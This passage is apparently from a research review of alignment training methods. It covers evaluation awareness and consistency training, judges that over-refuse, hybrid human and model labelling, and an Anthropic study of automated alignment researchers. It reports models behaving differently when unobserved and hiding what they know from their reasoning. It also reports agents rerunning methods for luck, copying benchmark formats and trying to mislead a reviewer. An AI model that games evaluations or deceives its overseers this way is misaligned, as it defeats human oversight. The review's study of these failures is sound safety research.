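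OpenAI points out that developers tend to turn the misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests, then improve models until they pass. If some models misbehave only when they believe nobody is watching, this process will correct the failures that monitoring catches and leave the others. Over many rounds, it could favour models that are good at judging when they are being watched.

*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a blog post, argues that more realistic scenarios can't stop models from recognising tests, because recognising a test helps a model earn reward. The post also opposes training on artificial honeypots when the tests use them too. It proposes consistency training, in which a model learns to behave the same way in openly hypothetical situations and in realistic ones, so that recognising a test would no longer change its behaviour.

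A reader objected that such training could teach a model to hide what it knows. If the prompt shows that the situation is a test, but the model is rewarded only for reasoning as if it were not, the model learns to leave true information out of its reasoning. The reader suggested rewarding only the final action, so that the model could mention the test freely. Another reader doubted that this would work, because a model might learn to treat everything in training as a test. It would then already behave consistently in training, leaving nothing to correct, but could still behave differently in real use.

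## Dividing the work between people and models

Developers need some human input to find and correct most of the problems described so far, such as biased judges and gaps in coverage. Having people review everything is too expensive, so developers have to decide where human review would help most.

### Sending the hard comparisons to people

One option is to let a judge model label the easy comparisons and send the others to people. Miranda and colleagues built an early system of this kind in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes the system as predicting how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixtures of human and model labels, then using those predictions to choose a mixture. Miranda and colleagues tested the resulting reward models directly and used them to pick the best of several sampled answers. They left open whether the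 benefits carry over to a model trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. That question matters because Lee and colleagues found that the less accurate of two reward models produced the better final model.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did train final models in *RLTHF*. GPT-4o first labels every comparison, and a reward model learns from those labels. The researchers then look for labels that conflict with the reward model's scores. Suppose GPT-4o usually chose helpful answers but chose the refusal in the question about household cleaners. The reward model has learned the general pattern and scores the helpful answer higher, so the label is suspect. The researchers reverse the labels with the strongest conflicts and send the next most doubtful ones to people. They train the next reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the model labels that look most reliable,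 then repeat the cycle.

People labelled 6% of the dialogue comparisons and 7% of the summary comparisons. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the final model to one that was only fine-tuned.

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on randomly chosen comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful comparisons | 58.1% | 62.3% |
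| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the comparisons carefully clearly beat choosing them at random. The win over full human labelling is less convincing because Xu and colleagues had changed many of the human labels. They considered many of the originals wrong, so they trained a reward model on them and reversed every label that didn't match its predictions, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. DPO worked better after this change, so many of the original labels probably were mistakes. But a developer who pays for labels gets the mistakes too, and would probably save less than these results suggest.

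The method can also miss consistent errors, because a reward model can only flag labels that conflict with the judge's other labels. If the judge is over-cautious about every question on chemicals, the reward model learns the same habit and does not flag those labels. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a few of the confident labels, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 of the 161,000 dialogue comparisons. Those checks would show if the judge had misunderstood the task, but probably not if it was wrong about a single subject.

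*Skywork-Reward-V2* divided the work similarly on a much larger scale. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set barely improved the reward model, while curated pairs improved it steadily.

More recent work also considers whose preferences the labels represent. A router that maximises average accuracy could buy no human labels for a small group whose tastes the judge gets wrong. *Who Should We Listen to More?* therefore chooses comparisons for human labelling by how well their labels would represent each of several personas. It uses the model's probabilities to label the remaining comparisons, then trains on both sets with DPO. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) adds a third kind of data, exact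 answers from people, which cost more than preferences. It derives a rule for splitting a budget, under which preferences are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price.

### Correcting an average

Routing tries to fix individual labels. If a developer only needs an average, such as the share of answers that are harmful, there is a simpler method that leaves every model label as it is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, average a large number of model labels, then correct the average using a small random sample that both people and the model have labelled:

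estimate = average model label on the large set + average of (human label − model label) on the small sample

Suppose a judge prefers the short safety warning in 47% of 100,000 comparisons. In a sample of 1,000 others, people prefer it 49% of the time and the judge 46%. The correction is 3 points, so the estimate is 50%. The judge's bias affects both parts of the formula and cancels on average, however large it is. What remains is random error:

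variance = Var(model label) / N + Var(human label − model label) / n

Here N is the size of the large set and n is the size of the small sample. With human labels alone, the variance would be Var(human label) / n. If N is very large, the first term is close to zero, and the correction lowers the variance whenever the differences between human and model labels vary less than the human labels do.

When people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a human label has a variance of 0.25. The difference between the model judge's label and the person's is 0 when they agree and +1 or −1 when they don't. If the judge has almost no overall bias, the positive and negative differences balance, and the variance of the difference equals the disagreement rate, d. Each human label used to correct the judge then gives as much precision as 0.25 / d human labels used alone. At 10% disagreement, 1,000 human labels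 give the same precision as 2,500 used alone. At 25%, the correction gains nothing, and above that it gives a less precise estimate than using human labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the model labels a weight, λ:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average model label on the large set − average model label on the small sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting λ = 0 gives an estimate from the human labels alone. In the evenly split case with a very large N, the best λ is 1 − 2d, and each human label then adds as much precision as 1 / (4d(1 − d)) labels used without the model.

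| Judge disagrees with people | Value of a human label, plain correction | Best weight | Value of a human label, weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.04 |

Some of the judges described earlier would save very little human labeling. PaLM 2 Large disagreed with people on 30.9% of helpfulness comparisons, so adding its judgments makes each human label worth 0.8 labels used alone with the plain correction and 1.2 with the weighted one. The judge in *BridgeAlign* disagreed with the majority of human ratings 14% of the time, which gives a weighted value of about 2.1.

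*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a more general rule. The share of human labels that a developer can save is roughly the squared correlation between the human and model labels, and for a simple average, no other unbiased method using the same model labels can save more. Noisy human labels therefore limit the savings even if the judge is perfect. If a single labeller is right 84% of the time, as estimated earlier for InstructGPT, a perfect judge would still disagree with 16% of the labels, and each human label would be worth at most about 1.9 labels used without the judge.

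With $1,000 and the invented prices used earlier, a developer could buy 850 human labels and 15,000 model labels, with 850 of the model labels on the same comparisons that people labeled. If the model and people disagreed on 10% of comparisons, the typical error would be about 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for people alone and 3.0 for the model alone.

### Rare failures and small samples

High agreement can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It agrees with people on 98.9% of answers, yet more than half of the answers it flags are harmless. With the plain correction, a human label would be worth about 0.9 ordinary ones, so the judge would make the estimate worse. The best weight raises that value to about 1.7. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which studies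 a related correction, finds the largest advantage near an even split, but many safety failures are much rarer than that.

A very small human sample is also risky because the correction is itself estimated from that sample. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found these corrections unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. That study estimated the coefficients of a statistical model, which is harder than estimating an average, so 200 is only a rough guide.

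Judges also differ in how much human labelling they save, so *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares automatic measures of quality on that basis. This seems more useful than comparing them by raw agreement, by which the judge of harmful answers would have looked nearly perfect.

Routing conflicts with this method, which needs a random sample of human labels. If people label only the hard comparisons, the judge looks worse than it is, and the correction is too large. A developer can fix this by giving every comparison some chance of being labeled by a person and reweighting the results. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches under one budget in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*. They choose which models to run on each item and collect more human labels where those models leave the most uncertainty.

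### Correcting the training loss

The same idea works for training, since a training loss is also an average. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, applied it to models that generate images. Their loss is:

loss = average loss with model labels on all pairs + average of (loss with human label − loss with model label) on the human-labelled pairs

The first term covers many pairs but biases the trained model towards the judge's preferences. The second removes that bias on average, however bad the judge is, provided the human-labelled pairs are a random sample.

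In effect, this exaggerates each human correction. Suppose the judge gives image A a 30% chance of being better and a person chooses A. The human label is 1, so the judge was off by 0.7. Human-labelled pairs made up half of each training batch, which doubles the correction, so the target becomes 0.3 + 2 × 0.7, or 1.7. A target above 1 can't be a probability, but it pushes the model harder than an ordinary human label would, to make up for the judge's similar mistakes on pairs nobody checked.

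The main experiment used 1,250 pairs labelled by humans and 3,750 labelled by a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. About 20 people then compared images without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, they preferred the debiased model to one trained on the same labels without the correction 54.1% of the time overall, and 57.3% of the time for visual quality. A model trained on 5,000 human labels beat the debiased one 54.0% of the time overall. The correction therefore recovered only part of the benefit of collecting four times as many human labels.

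Automatic scores looked better, with the debiased model matching or nearly matching the one trained only on human labels. By these scores, the correction made much less difference on a second dataset, where the judge agreed with people on about 93% of pairs, than on this one, where it agreed on about 83%. The correction also helped little when the image model labelled its own training pairs. A labeller already trained on the human labels tends to reproduce them, leaving hardly any difference to correct, even if the labeller is wrong about new pairs.

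All this evidence comes from images, and most of it concerns how good they look. The same formula would apply to a language model's answers, but the evidence doesn't show how well it would correct an over-cautious judge. A safety dataset might contain only a few human-labelled examples of the judge's mistake, in which case each would have a large and erratic effect on training.

### Automated alignment researchers

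People also invent training methods and decide what data to generate. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether models could do this work. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and obeying prompt injections. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open model.

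Each agent read the other agents' results and a survey of earlier research, then described a new method. A monitor checked the code, and the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The score measured how much of the gap to perfect performance the method had closed, and a method that failed to improve any one benchmark scored zero. Agents could not use training data written by themselves or by a larger model, so about three-quarters of the methods used text from the small model itself.

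An agent devised the best method against deception, which trained the model to correct false statements placed in its prompt. The training also included the same prompts with true statements instead, which the model had to accept. Without these, it might have learned to contradict everything. WildTeaming's harmless look-alikes serve the same purpose.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general ability allowed these drops because its small samples could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

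For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

The comparison was uneven, as the study acknowledges. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Another experiment is a better guide to the value of human ideas. Agents given one of the 30 ideas as a starting point did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, so repeated testing probably mattered more than the initial idea.

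In an earlier Anthropic study, people could learn from their results as they worked. The task was to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Two researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Agents recovered 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. This is better evidence that agents can outperform people at such searches, though the study involved only two people and one narrow problem.

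Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 generated data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset contained only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used that audit to choose among its attempts, so the score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

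### What the agents need from people

The agents could make progress only because each failure had a score. People chose the benchmarks, reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. The choice mattered a lot because methods optimised on a single benchmark didn't generalise. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, and one that appears only after days of agentic work would take far longer to measure than these failures did.

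Agents judged by a score also have an incentive to cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier result, but in ten it copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method. The researchers warn that an agent more intent on reward could do more damage.

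One proposal is for people to build the benchmarks, agents to search for promising methods, and people to refine what the agents find. This moves human effort from producing data to deciding what counts as a failure, which seems sensible for deception or jailbreaks. It is harder to apply to moral questions that thoughtful people disagree about, because the people building the benchmark would have to choose an answer first.

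### Paying people to write the data

testingthewaters (2026), in *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*, argues for almost the opposite use of human effort. The blog post, from November 2026, proposes that AI companies pay scholars and moral thinkers from many traditions to write out how they would reason through hard cases. They would also play the assistant in long conversations, which would produce text faster than essays. The post suggests 2 gigabytes or more, with some held back for testing. It argues that generated documents are less varied than human writing and that models can recognise their style.

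The post reports no experiment, but other research supports parts of its argument. Generated data can lose rare content, and Kutasov and colleagues showed that a fairly small set of examples of thoughtful ethical advice can change a model's behaviour in very different situations. But Claude wrote that advice, so the result shows that good examples are valuable without showing that people need to write them.

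However, always preferring human text made the *BridgeAlign* model worse on human-preference tasks, though carefully commissioned essays might do better than the web documents used there. Anyone commissioning essays would also have to make sure that the writers didn't use a language model.

Cost is a serious obstacle at the proposed scale. Two gigabytes of English is about 330 million words. If scholars write 500 words an hour and earn $90 an hour, Mercor's average rate, writing that much would cost about $60 million. Conversations would be cheaper per word. A large AI company could afford either, but few other organizations could.

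A useful test could be much smaller. Anthropic's advice dataset had 3 million tokens, or a little over 2 million words, which would cost about $400,000 at the same rates. A developer could give the same dilemmas to people and to a model, train one copy of a model on each set of answers, and compare the copies on new cases. Writers from several traditions would need to help judge the results, since a single judge model might favor answers in a familiar style. Even if the human answers were no better for training, automated researchers could use them as a test for moral questions that existing benchmarks leave out.
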